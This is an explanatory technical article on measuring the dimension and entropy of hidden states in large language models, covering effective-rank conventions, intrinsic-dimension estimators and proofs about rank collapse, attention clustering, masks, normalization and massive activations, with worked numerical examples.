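# Dimensionality and Entropy of Hidden States in Large Language Models

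## What hidden states are and how their dimension and entropy are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting its next piece. To make each prediction, the model turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that list at each layer. The dimension of a set of hidden states is the number of independent directions in which they differ. Their entropy measures how evenly their variation is spread across those directions. Researchers compute both quantities to study how a model processes language, how training changes it, and how the geometry of its hidden states relates to the text it reads or writes. The methods come from linear algebra, information theory and nearest-neighbour statistics, and some terms are ambiguous. "Effective rank" has two definitions that give different numbers for the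 same data, and "entropy" can mean either of two quantities with no fixed relation between them.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector of $D$ numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with 32 layers and a $D$ of 4,096.

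These models are transformers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer adds the outputs of both to the vector it received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of that total after the layer's attention and MLP updates.

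Attention works as follows. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per token. Three learned matrices turn it into queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

The softmax function exponentiates each number in a list and divides each result by their total, which yields positive weights that sum to one. Each token receives a weighted average of value vectors, with more weight on tokens whose keys match its query. The mask $M$ sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so the first token can attend only to itself and the last token can attend to the entire prompt.

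After the final layer, the model takes the inner product $u_i^\top h$ of the last token's hidden state $h$ with a stored vector $u_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns these inner products into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers call this step unembedding.

### Two kinds of point cloud

Dimension and entropy, as used here, are properties of a set of hidden states, not of a single one. The set forms a point cloud in which each hidden state is one point in $D$-dimensional space. Researchers assemble the cloud in two ways.

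The first is to take all tokens of one prompt at one layer, so that a paragraph of 200 tokens gives 200 points. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, call the entropy of this cloud prompt entropy. It is low when the model gives the tokens of a prompt similar vectors. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, estimate the dimension of such a cloud for each text. They discard texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates vary too much on short texts.

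The other way is to take one vector from each of many prompts. Cheng and colleagues use 10,000 sequences at a time, each 20 tokens long, and keep only the last token's vector from each. They choose the last token because the attention mask allows only its hidden state to contain information about the whole sequence, and only that state is used to predict the next token. For their "dataset entropy", Skean and colleagues instead use the mean of all the token vectors in a prompt. A cloud of means and a cloud of last-token vectors can differ in dimension even when the prompts are the same.

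The width of a prompt's own cloud does not determine the width of the cloud across prompts. If 10,000 varied prompts all end in the words "the answer is", the tokens inside each prompt may lie far apart while the 10,000 last tokens lie close together. Conversely, a prompt that repeats one word a hundred times may have a narrow cloud, but its last token may still lie far from those of other prompts. The number of points also limits the measured dimension. Twenty points span at most 20 directions, so a prompt of 20 tokens cannot score above 20 on any of the linear counts below, whatever the value of $D$.

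### Counting directions by their share of variance

Stack the $N$ hidden states of a cloud as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The first principal direction is the one along which the cloud varies most. The second is the direction at right angles to it that takes up most of the remaining variance, and so on. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along direction $i$ and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ for its share of the total. The shares are non-negative and sum to one, so every formula for the entropy of a probability distribution applies to them. Skean and colleagues use the general family

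$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

which they call matrix-based entropy. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the Shannon entropy, and this is the version most studies report:

$$S_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

This is the representation entropy. It is zero if all variance lies along one direction and $\log k$ if the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation with speculative decoding, computes $S_1$ at each layer of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and uses it to choose layers.

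An entropy in logarithmic units is hard to picture, so researchers often exponentiate it. The quantity $\exp(S_1)$ is one version of the effective rank, and it reads as a number of directions in real use. The participation ratio does the same job with another formula:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \exp(S_2).$$

It gives more weight to large shares. It also takes little compute, because the sum of squares can be calculated directly from the entries of the matrix $ZZ^\top$, without finding the principal directions. Anisotropy is an even cruder measure, since it is only the largest share, $p_1$.

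Take a cloud with variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy is

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The exponential is 2.56. The participation ratio is $1/(0.49 + 0.03) = 1.92$, and the anisotropy is 0.7. Four equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39 nats and a count of exactly 4 by both formulas. The uneven cloud also extends in four directions, and its ordinary rank, which ignores how much it extends in each, is 4 as well.

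### Conventions that change the number

The term effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of matrix rank that varies continuously, so that an algorithm could minimise it. They divide each of a matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ by their sum, then exponentiate the Shannon entropy of the resulting distribution. The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it doesn't change when the matrix is rescaled or rotated.

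The singular values of a centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Applied to $Z$, the 2007 definition therefore measures the evenness of these square roots, which are more even than the variances themselves. For the uneven cloud, the square roots are 0.837, 0.316, 0.316 and 0.316. Dividing them by their sum gives 0.469, 0.177, 0.177 and 0.177, and an effective rank of 3.58, compared with 2.56 from the variance shares.

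| Quantity | Formula | Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Four equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation entropy | $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.94 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Effective rank from variance shares | $\exp(S_1)$ | 2.56 | 4 |
| Effective rank from singular values | same, with $\sqrt{p_i}/\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}$ in place of $p_i$ | 3.58 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum p_i^2$ | 1.92 | 4 |
| Anisotropy | $p_1$ | 0.70 | 0.25 |
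| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | 1.43 | 4 |

Roy and Vetterli justify their effective rank with a result that L. L. Campbell proved in 1960, but for a cloud of hidden states that result supports $\exp(S_1)$ as the better count. It concerns $R$ independent random vectors, each with $M$ coordinates along the principal directions, and the $M^R$ products formed by taking one coordinate from each vector. Most of these products contribute almost nothing to the total variance. If $K$ is the number of products one must keep for the error to vanish, then $K^{1/R}$ approaches the exponential of the entropy as $R$ grows. This entropy is computed from variances, as $S_1$ is. For the uneven cloud, one must therefore keep about $2.56^R$ of the $4^R$ products. The 2007 formula gives $\exp(S_1)$ when it is applied to the covariance matrix instead of the data matrix.

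The choice also determines whether a published theorem is true. Theorem 1 in the preprint by Skean and colleagues states that effective rank is at most $\exp(S_1)$, and the preprint cites the 2007 paper for the definition. Under that definition the uneven cloud is a counterexample, since its effective rank is 3.58 and its $\exp(S_1)$ is 2.56. The proof scales the singular values $\sigma_i$ and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ separately so that each list sums to one, but still assumes $\sigma_i^2 = \lambda_i$. It then infers that every $\sigma_i$ is at least as large as its $\lambda_i$, which is possible for two lists with the same sum only if they are identical. Squaring the singular values concentrates the shares, which lowers their entropy, so effective rank is at least $\exp(S_1)$ for every cloud.

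The theorem needs a different definition of effective rank. If effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, the two sides are equal and the bound is trivial. If it is the participation ratio, the bound holds and is informative because $S_2$ never exceeds $S_1$. Here $S_2$ is 1.92 and $S_1$ is 2.56. The paper's entropy measurements do not depend on the theorem, since they apply the entropy formula directly. But the theorem does not justify converting an effective rank from one paper into a lower bound on the entropy in another.

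Xu (2026) mixes conventions in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, computing an effective rank from unsquared singular values, a stable rank from squared ones, and a dataset entropy with base-2 logarithms. Both ranks describe the model's weight matrices, and only the entropy describes hidden states. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value; for a centred point cloud it would be the reciprocal of anisotropy. An entropy of 0.94 nats is 1.36 bits in base 2, and the count is the same as long as it is computed as $2^{1.36}$ and not $e^{1.36}$.

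Centring has a larger effect. The $\lambda_i$ are variances only if one first subtracts the mean of the cloud from every point, and the formula of Skean and colleagues, which takes the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, omits this step. Suppose the uneven cloud has a total variance of 1 and its mean lies 3 units from the origin, perpendicular to the other four directions. The offset then adds a fifth direction with $\lambda = 3^2 = 9$. The shares become 0.9, 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the exponential of the entropy falls from 2.56 to 1.52, although the shape of the cloud has not changed. A single hidden state far longer than all others, a massive activation, can lower the count in the same way.

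### Intrinsic dimension

All of the counts above look for straight directions. Consider the curve

$$t \mapsto (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 30t,\ \sin 30t).$$

As $t$ runs evenly from 0 to $2\pi$, the point varies equally along 60 perpendicular directions, so the curve's effective rank and participation ratio are both exactly 60. But its intrinsic dimension is 1, because $t$ alone determines the position of every point. In general, the intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, even if it bends through many more directions on a large scale.

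Effective dimension can also underestimate intrinsic dimension. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, gives the example of solid ellipsoids. All of them have intrinsic dimension 3, since a point inside one can move in three independent ways, but their effective dimension falls from 3 to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 as the variance concentrates on fewer axes. The ellipsoid with effective dimension 2 looks less like a disc than the one with 2.5, so an effective dimension of 2 does not mean that the data lie on a flat sheet.

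The linear dimension of hidden states appears to be larger than their intrinsic dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 10 for typical texts and a linear dimension of about 60, which they take as a sign of strong curvature. They obtained the figure of 60 indirectly, by correlating intrinsic dimension with the share of variance that the top $k$ directions explain. The correlation peaked sharply near $k = 60$. This peak shows the cut-off at which explained variance correlates most strongly with intrinsic dimension, but it does not establish that the hidden states spread across 60 directions.

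Researchers have to estimate intrinsic dimension from a finite sample, usually from the distances between neighbouring points, because no formula gives it directly, as one does for entropy. A common estimator, TwoNN (short for two nearest neighbours), has four steps.

1. For each point, measure the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, which is never below 1. Because it is a ratio, the overall size of the cloud drops out.
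3. Assume that the points have roughly constant density as far as the second neighbour. The volume of a $d$-dimensional ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius, and the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre is therefore $t^{-d}$, which gives
$$P(\mu \le t) = 1 - t^{-d}, \qquad t \ge 1.$$
4. Find the value of $d$ for which this formula best fits the observed distribution of ratios. Taking logarithms makes this easy: $-\ln(1 - P)$ plotted against $\ln \mu$ is a straight line through the origin, and its slope is $d$.

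The formula gives a median ratio of $2^{1/d}$. The second neighbour is therefore typically twice as far away as the first on a line, 1.41 times as far on a surface, and only 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. High dimensions are difficult to measure because their medians are so close together; those for 10 and 11 dimensions differ by less than 0.01. On the curve with 60 linear directions, a dense sample gives ratios typical of a line, because the two nearest neighbours of any point lie along the curve.

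TwoNN looks only at the smallest scale that the data offer, and the answer can depend on scale. Under a magnifying glass a piece of thread has thickness and is three-dimensional. At arm's length it is a line. Wound into a ball and viewed from across the room, it is three-dimensional again. In a cloud of hidden states, noise corresponds to the thickness and curvature to the winding. GRIDE (the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), which Cheng and colleagues use, deals with this by comparing more distant neighbours: it takes the distance to neighbour number $2k$ over the distance to neighbour number $k$. Call this ratio $\mu$ again. The ball that reaches to the nearer of the two neighbours fills a share $v = \mu^{-d}$ of the volume of the ball that reaches to the farther one. Under locally uniform density this share has the probability density

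$$g(v) = \frac{[v(1-v)]^{k-1}}{B(k,k)}, \qquad 0 < v < 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant. With $k = 1$ all shares are equally likely, which is the TwoNN case. The estimate is the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable, on the assumption that the ratios of different points are independent. Cheng and colleagues repeat the calculation for a range of $k$ and look by eye for a plateau, a stretch of scales over which the estimate hardly moves. The density must then be nearly constant over a wider neighbourhood than TwoNN needs.

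The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) uses the distances from each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours rather than a single ratio. The number of points within a small radius $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^d$, so the MLE finds the dimension $d$ that best fits these distances and averages over points. Because it estimates $d$ at each point, it can also show whether some regions of the cloud have a higher dimension than others.

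Persistent homology dimension is estimated from the whole cloud rather than from individual neighbourhoods. In the form that matters here, one draws $n$ points from the cloud and connects them by the shortest network of straight segments between them, the minimum spanning tree. In $d$ dimensions the total length of this tree grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$. One repeats this with larger samples, plots the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of $n$, and measures the slope $s$. The dimension is $1/(1-s)$. On a curve the slope is 0, because the tree already runs the length of the curve and more points do not lengthen it. On a surface the slope is 0.5. At dimension 10 it is 0.9, and overestimating it by just 0.01 raises the estimated dimension to 11.1. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same text can give different dimensions.

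Pedashenko and colleagues compared persistent homology dimension, MLE, TwoNN and a fourth method, TLE, on hidden states from three models. The estimates tended to rise and fall together, with pairwise correlations above 0.45. Persistent homology dimension tracked the others best, and TwoNN deviated most. The researchers warn, however, that values from different estimators are not directly comparable. All of these methods also make assumptions about how the points are arranged, which may not hold for real hidden states.

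### Representation entropy and prediction entropy

The entropy most people associate with language models is a different one. At each position the model assigns a probability $P_i$ to every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the prediction entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i.$$

Next-token entropy is high when many continuations are about equally likely and near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its average over a text is the cross-entropy, the loss that training reduces. Representation entropy uses the same formula as next-token entropy, but its $p_i$ are shares of the variance in a set of hidden states instead of token probabilities.

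Pedashenko and colleagues give a construction that separates the geometry of the hidden states from the prediction entropy. In a small version of it, hidden states have four coordinates and the vocabulary contains 1,001 tokens. A thousand of these are near-synonyms that share the unembedding vector $(1,1,1,1)$, and the last has $(-1,-1,-1,-1)$. Suppose the four tokens of a prompt have the hidden states $(10,0,0,0)$, $(0,10,0,0)$, $(0,0,10,0)$ and $(0,0,0,10)$. These are perpendicular, so the representation entropy, computed without centring, has its maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. Each state gives every synonym a score of 10 and the last token a score of $-10$. The model therefore assigns each synonym a probability of almost exactly 1/1000, and the prediction entropy is $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ nats.

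Reversing the sign of every hidden state preserves all distances and inner products within the cloud, so the representation entropy and intrinsic dimension stay the same. But the odd token now has a score of 10 and the synonyms have $-10$, so the odd token gets nearly all the probability and the prediction entropy is below 0.0001 nats. This is the case of high representation entropy with low prediction entropy. The reverse case occurs if all four tokens have the hidden state $(10,0,0,0)$. The cloud is then a single point with a representation entropy of zero, while the prediction entropy returns to 6.91 nats.

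Pedashenko and colleagues add two more arguments directed at intrinsic dimension. First, multiplying all final hidden states by a constant leaves their dimension unchanged, but a small constant makes the prediction nearly uniform and a large one makes it nearly certain. In models that normalise the final hidden state just before unembedding, as many do, this argument applies to the states after normalisation. Second, thickening a surface very slightly in every direction raises its dimension to that of the surrounding space but barely changes the average prediction entropy, because prediction entropy is a continuous function of position.

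These constructions show that no formula can convert one quantity into the other. The two could still be correlated in trained models, where a single training process shapes both the hidden states and the unembedding vectors.

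## What has been proved about collapse

Attention averages over tokens, so applying it repeatedly makes their vectors more alike. In a network that did nothing else, all tokens of a prompt would eventually share one hidden state. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. The representation entropy of such a matrix, computed without centring, is zero. Mathematicians have proved that collapse occurs in some simplified transformers and have constructed others in which it doesn't. Whether collapse occurs depends on which parts of the transformer a proof includes.

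### Attention without skip connections

Suppose two tokens have hidden states that are the single numbers 0 and 10. Each token gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. The first layer moves the states to 4 and 6, the second to 4.8 and 5.2, and the third to 4.96 and 5.04. Each layer shrinks the gap to a fifth of its previous size.

In a real attention layer, the weights depend on the hidden states, which speeds up the collapse once the tokens are close. Suppose the two tokens are at $-r$ and $r$, and the attention score of a pair is the product of their values. The token at $r$ has a score of $r^2$ with itself and $-r^2$ with the other token, so the softmax-weighted average moves it to $r\tanh(r^2)$. If $r$ starts at 0.5, the gap between the tokens falls from 1 to 0.24, 0.0037 and about $10^{-8}$ over three layers. For small $r$, $\tanh(r^2)$ is nearly $r^2$, so each layer roughly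 cubes $r$.

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that the same collapse happens with many tokens, many dimensions and several attention heads (parallel copies of attention within one layer). They split the matrix of hidden states into a shared part and a residual, $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + \Delta$, where every row of the shared part is $x^\top$. The argument has three steps.

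1. The attention scores contain a term that is quadratic in $\Delta$. Every other term either adds the same number to all of a token's scores, in which case the softmax cancels it, or is the same for every token.
2. If $\Delta$ is small, all tokens therefore have nearly the same attention weights. The weights differ between tokens by an amount of order $\Delta^2$.
3. Identical weights would give every token the same average. The new residual comes only from differences in weights applied to differences in vectors, so it is of order $\Delta^3$.

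For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the theorem states

$$\|\Delta_L\| \le a^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|\Delta_0\|^{3^L}, \qquad a = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of each head's weights, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the geometric mean of a matrix's largest row sum and largest column sum, in absolute values. The bound shrinks with depth only if $\sqrt{a}\,\|\Delta_0\|$ is below 1. With $a = 0.04$ and an initial residual of 1, it is 0.04 after one layer, 0.0000026 after two and below $10^{-18}$ after three. With an initial residual of 10, it is 40 after one layer and grows from there, so it does not guarantee collapse. The two-token example also collapses slowly when the tokens start far apart. At $r = 2$ each token attends almost entirely to itself, and the gap falls only from 4 to 3.9 after 32 layers.

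In experiments, collapse extended well beyond the region that the theorem covers. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three older language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. Skip connections add a layer's output to its input. Without them, the hidden states of all three models collapsed rapidly on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each.

They proved less about why complete transformers avoid collapse. They showed that with skip connections there are infinitely many weight settings for which the residual never shrinks, at any depth. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention adds nothing and the input passes through unchanged. This shows that collapse is avoidable, though no useful model has such weights. For MLPs without skip connections, they multiplied $a$ by the largest factor by which an MLP can magnify a difference. A larger upper bound allows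 slower collapse but does not prove that it happens.

They also wrote a network with skip connections as a sum over paths, each passing through attention in some layers and bypassing it in the others. By the theorem, long paths should lose the differences between tokens and short ones should keep them. They tested this in small six-layer networks trained to memorise labels, sort letters and find convex hulls. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing.

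### Clusters when each layer adds to its input

With a skip connection, the two tokens at $-r$ and $r$ move apart instead of together, even though attention still averages over both. The second token now moves to $r + r\tanh(r^2)$, so from the same start the gap grows from 1 to 1.24, then 1.70, then 2.76.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, studied this case with depth as continuous time. Each token moves according to

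$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j P_{ij} V x_j,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $V$ is here the value matrix itself. The model has one head, no MLPs and no normalization, and it uses the same weights at every depth. Because tokens can grow without limit, the theorems describe rescaled tokens $z_i = e^{-tV}x_i$. The limit depends on $V$:

- If $V$ is the identity and the query and key matrices satisfy a positivity condition, every rescaled token converges to the origin or to the boundary of a convex polytope. In simulations the tokens gather at its corners, which are usually far fewer than the tokens.
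- If the eigenvalue of $V$ with the largest magnitude is positive and belongs to a single direction, and a similar condition holds along that direction, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes.
- If $V$ is minus the identity and the query and key matrices cancel to the identity, all tokens shrink to the origin, even without rescaling.

The hyperplane theorem is closest to trained models, since some of ALBERT's value matrices meet its condition. But it limits only one coordinate, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the tokens can still spread out in the other 4,095. Tokens can therefore cluster in this sense and still have a high effective rank.

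Adding normalization brings back a single cluster. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) kept the skip connections, set the query, key and value matrices to the identity, and held every token at length one, so the tokens move on a sphere. In three or more dimensions, tokens from almost every starting position then converge to one point, however sharply attention focuses. The tokens at $-r$ and $r$ correspond to two opposite points on the sphere, which is one of the starting positions that don't converge.

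The proof is simplest when there are no more tokens than dimensions. Randomly placed tokens then almost surely lie in one open hemisphere, so some direction $w$ has a positive inner product with all of them. The token farthest from $w$ has the smallest inner product with it. Attention pulls this token toward the others, so the smallest inner product can never fall, and it can stop rising only when all tokens coincide. The argument needs only positive attention weights, so it holds for any query and key matrices, but the value matrix must still be the identity.

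How long the collapse takes depends heavily on $\beta$, which in this model multiplies the attention scores and so controls how sharply attention focuses. For $n$ tokens that start at right angles, symmetry keeps all pairs at the same cosine similarity $\gamma$, and

$$\dot{\gamma} = \frac{2e^{\beta\gamma}(1-\gamma)\big((n-1)\gamma+1\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\gamma}}.$$

With 100 tokens and $\beta = 1$, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.9 in about 3.4 units of time. With $\beta = 10$, it takes more than 200. If one layer counts as one unit, a 32-layer model would collapse early with $\beta = 1$ but hardly begin to collapse with $\beta = 10$.

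In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens quickly form a few clusters that merge only much later. The researchers could not explain this intermediate stage theoretically, but they found a similar pattern when they ran ALBERT on one Wikipedia paragraph. The number of token pairs with a cosine similarity near 1 kept growing until the last of the model's 24 layers, and grew further when they ran it for 48. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer, as the theory assumes, but most language models use different weights in each layer.

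Newer theory suggests that clusters can persist. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) analyses normalized attention in the limit where the number of tokens and the dimension grow together. At small $\beta$, the tokens still collapse to rank one. Above a threshold value of $\beta$, attention amplifies small differences in similarity and the tokens settle into many small clusters. These arrangements are fixed points, so further layers leave them unchanged. This result is compatible with the single-cluster theorem, which applies to a fixed number of tokens as depth goes to infinity. Unlike in language models, tokens in the 2026 model cannot attend to themselves.

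### Masks and normalization

The first proofs assumed that every token attends to every other, whereas most language models use a causal mask. The mask does not prevent collapse in pure attention. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 6 and 12, and each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The first token attends only to itself and stays at 0. The other two move to 3 and 6, then to 1.5 and 3, and keep approaching 0.

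Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved this for any mask with at least one token that can influence all others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Without skip connections, MLPs or normalization, and with value matrices whose products stay bounded, the distance of the hidden states from their mean after $t$ layers is at most

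$$C\,(1-\epsilon^{\rho})^{t/\rho}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on every permitted attention weight, and $\rho$ is the number of steps the influential token needs to reach all others. For a causal mask, $\rho$ is 1. If each token can attend only to itself and its immediate predecessor, $\rho$ is one less than the number of tokens, and the bound falls far more slowly. In the paper's tests on attention-only versions of BERT, narrower masks slowed the collapse.

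Unlike the cubic bound, this theorem covers any starting position, but it guarantees little collapse for a long prompt at realistic depth. The last of 1,000 tokens divides its attention among all 1,000, so its smallest weight is at most 0.001. After 32 layers the bound has fallen by at most 3 per cent. Real collapse may be much faster than the theorem guarantees.

Normalization can prevent collapse altogether. Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role, because one can absorb its scaling factors into the weight matrices. Those factors depend on the input, however, so the limit $\beta$ on the size of the weights no longer follows. Wu and colleagues found a counterexample with two tokens in two dimensions. The second token attends equally to both tokens, and the value matrix is

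$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1 & w\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w > 1.$$

Let $w = 1.25$, and suppose the first token is at $(0, 1)$ and the second at $(-0.8, -0.6)$. The value matrix doesn't change the first token. The second token's average is $(-0.4, 0.2)$, which the value matrix maps to $(-0.4, -0.3)$. This vector has length 0.5 and points in the second token's original direction, so normalization returns it to $(-0.8, -0.6)$, and the two tokens stay distinct at every depth. Without normalization, the second token would move from $(-0.4, -0.3)$ to $(-0.2, 0.1)$ and then $(-0.1, 0.425)$, converging to the first token.

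The example generalises to longer prompts and more dimensions. With suitable weights, a causal attention network with normalization has at least $2^k$ fixed arrangements of rank $k$, for every $k$ up to the maximum, and a set of inputs with positive probability never converges to rank one. The theorem does not imply that inputs reach the high-rank arrangements, and in simulations the regions that lead to them were small.

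Whether normalization prevents collapse still depends on the weights. Wu and colleagues proved that, even with normalization, tokens under a causal mask collapse exponentially if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and no two tokens start at an obtuse angle to each other. This result does not apply to their counterexample because its value matrix shears the plane.

### Long prompts with the same final state

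Hidden states can also collapse across prompts. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) attribute some of language models' failures at simple copying and counting to representational collapse. The last-token states of two different long prompts can become so close that the computer's number format cannot distinguish them. If this happens at the final layer, the model predicts the same next token for both prompts, even when the correct answers differ.

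A single layer of uniform attention can show the effect. If a prompt is $n$ ones followed by a zero, and each token's hidden state is its digit, then the last token's average is $n/(n+1)$. Adding another one before the zero changes the average to $(n+1)/(n+2)$. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the only numbers between 0.5 and 1 are multiples of 1/256. For $n = 10$ the two averages round to 233/256 and 235/256, so the layer can still distinguish ten ones from eleven. For $n = 100$ both round to 253/256, so the layer gives the same output for 100 ones as for 101.

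The effect requires attention to spread out as prompts grow. If all attention scores lie between $-S$ and $S$, no token's weight in a prompt of $n$ tokens can exceed $e^{2S}/n$, so a sufficiently long prompt dilutes every token. The limit is $7.4/n$ for $S = 1$, but about $22{,}000/n$ for $S = 5$, which does not restrict the weights until the prompt has more than about 22,000 tokens. Also, two nearly identical prompts can have close hidden states without the hidden states of varied prompts forming a narrow cloud.

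### One very long vector

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the entropy of a prompt's cloud of hidden states when the first token's vector is a massive activation. The theorem concerns a single matrix of hidden states and makes no assumptions about layers or weights.

Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors, and $c = M/R$. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and token $i$'s vector, and let $\alpha$ be the average of $\cos^2\theta_i$ over the other tokens, weighted by their vectors' squared lengths. Then $\alpha$ is 0 if the other vectors are all perpendicular to $x_0$ and 1 if they all lie on the line through $x_0$.

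1. The squared largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all directions $v$ of length one. Any particular $v$ therefore gives a lower bound.
2. Choose the direction of $x_0$. The first token contributes $M$ and token $i$ contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.
3. The squared singular values sum to $M + R$. Dividing by this total shows that the largest share, the anisotropy computed without centring, is at least
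$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$
4. For a given largest share, the entropy is highest when the remainder spreads evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank. As long as $p$ is at least $1/r$, a larger first share only lowers this maximum. Hence
$$S_1 \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

Suppose the first token's squared length is 100 times the sum of the others' squared lengths, the other tokens have no alignment with it, and the rank is 100. Then $p = 100/101 = 0.990$, and the three terms of the bound are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.045. The entropy is at most 0.10 nats, which corresponds to an effective rank of at most 1.11. If all 100 directions were equal, the entropy would reach its maximum of $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats and the effective rank would be 100.

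The other 99 tokens may still differ from one another as much as possible. If they are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the bound of 0.10 nats is exact, but removing the first token raises the entropy to $\ln 99 = 4.60$ nats. Subtracting the mean from all 100 tokens would barely change the result, because the first token would remain far from the others. Many language models also normalise hidden states just before attention. If this gives all 100 perpendicular vectors the same length, the entropy rises to 4.61 nats. An entropy near zero in the residual stream therefore doesn't imply that the next attention layer receives nearly identical vectors.

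Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the bound with measured entropy in Pythia 410M and Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers, where the first token is massive, the bound nearly equals the measured entropy, and the alignment term contributes little. The bound is loose in Pythia's early layers. Gemma 7B reaches a high $c$ because the other tokens' vectors shrink while the first token's vector stays long. The theorem covers only one massive token. With $k$ massive tokens, the hidden states could spread along $k$ dominant directions, which permits an entropy near $\ln k$. The theorem also does not explain what produces the long vector, though ablations that remove it raise the entropy in several models.

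### How far the proofs reach

The theorem on massive activations is about matrices, so it applies to any trained model. Each result on how tokens move from layer to layer leaves out parts of the transformer.

| Result | Skip connections | Normalization | Weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, cubic bound | No | No | Limited in size | One vector, from a small residual |
| Wu and colleagues, masks | No | No | Limited in size, including products of value matrices | One vector |
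| Wu and colleagues, fixed arrangements | No | Yes | Specially chosen | Collapse avoidable |
| Geshkovski and colleagues, polytopes and hyperplanes | Yes | Rescaling instead | Same at every depth | Depends on the value matrix |
| Geshkovski and colleagues, sphere | Yes | Yes | Identity value matrix | One point |

None of these results covers a model that has skip connections, normalization, MLPs and weights that can differ freely from layer to layer. So they don't establish whether a trained model collapses within its actual number of layers.

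Measurements suggest that the hidden states of trained models become more alike across tokens with depth but do not collapse completely. Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. Cosine similarities between tokens rose with depth, but the hidden states kept full rank at every layer, with smallest singular values well above zero. Vectors can be very similar and still have full rank. For example, 128 unit vectors with pairwise similarities of 0.9 have rank 128, although their anisotropy is 0.90 and their effective rank from variance shares is only 2.2. After centring, the same vectors vary equally in 127 directions.

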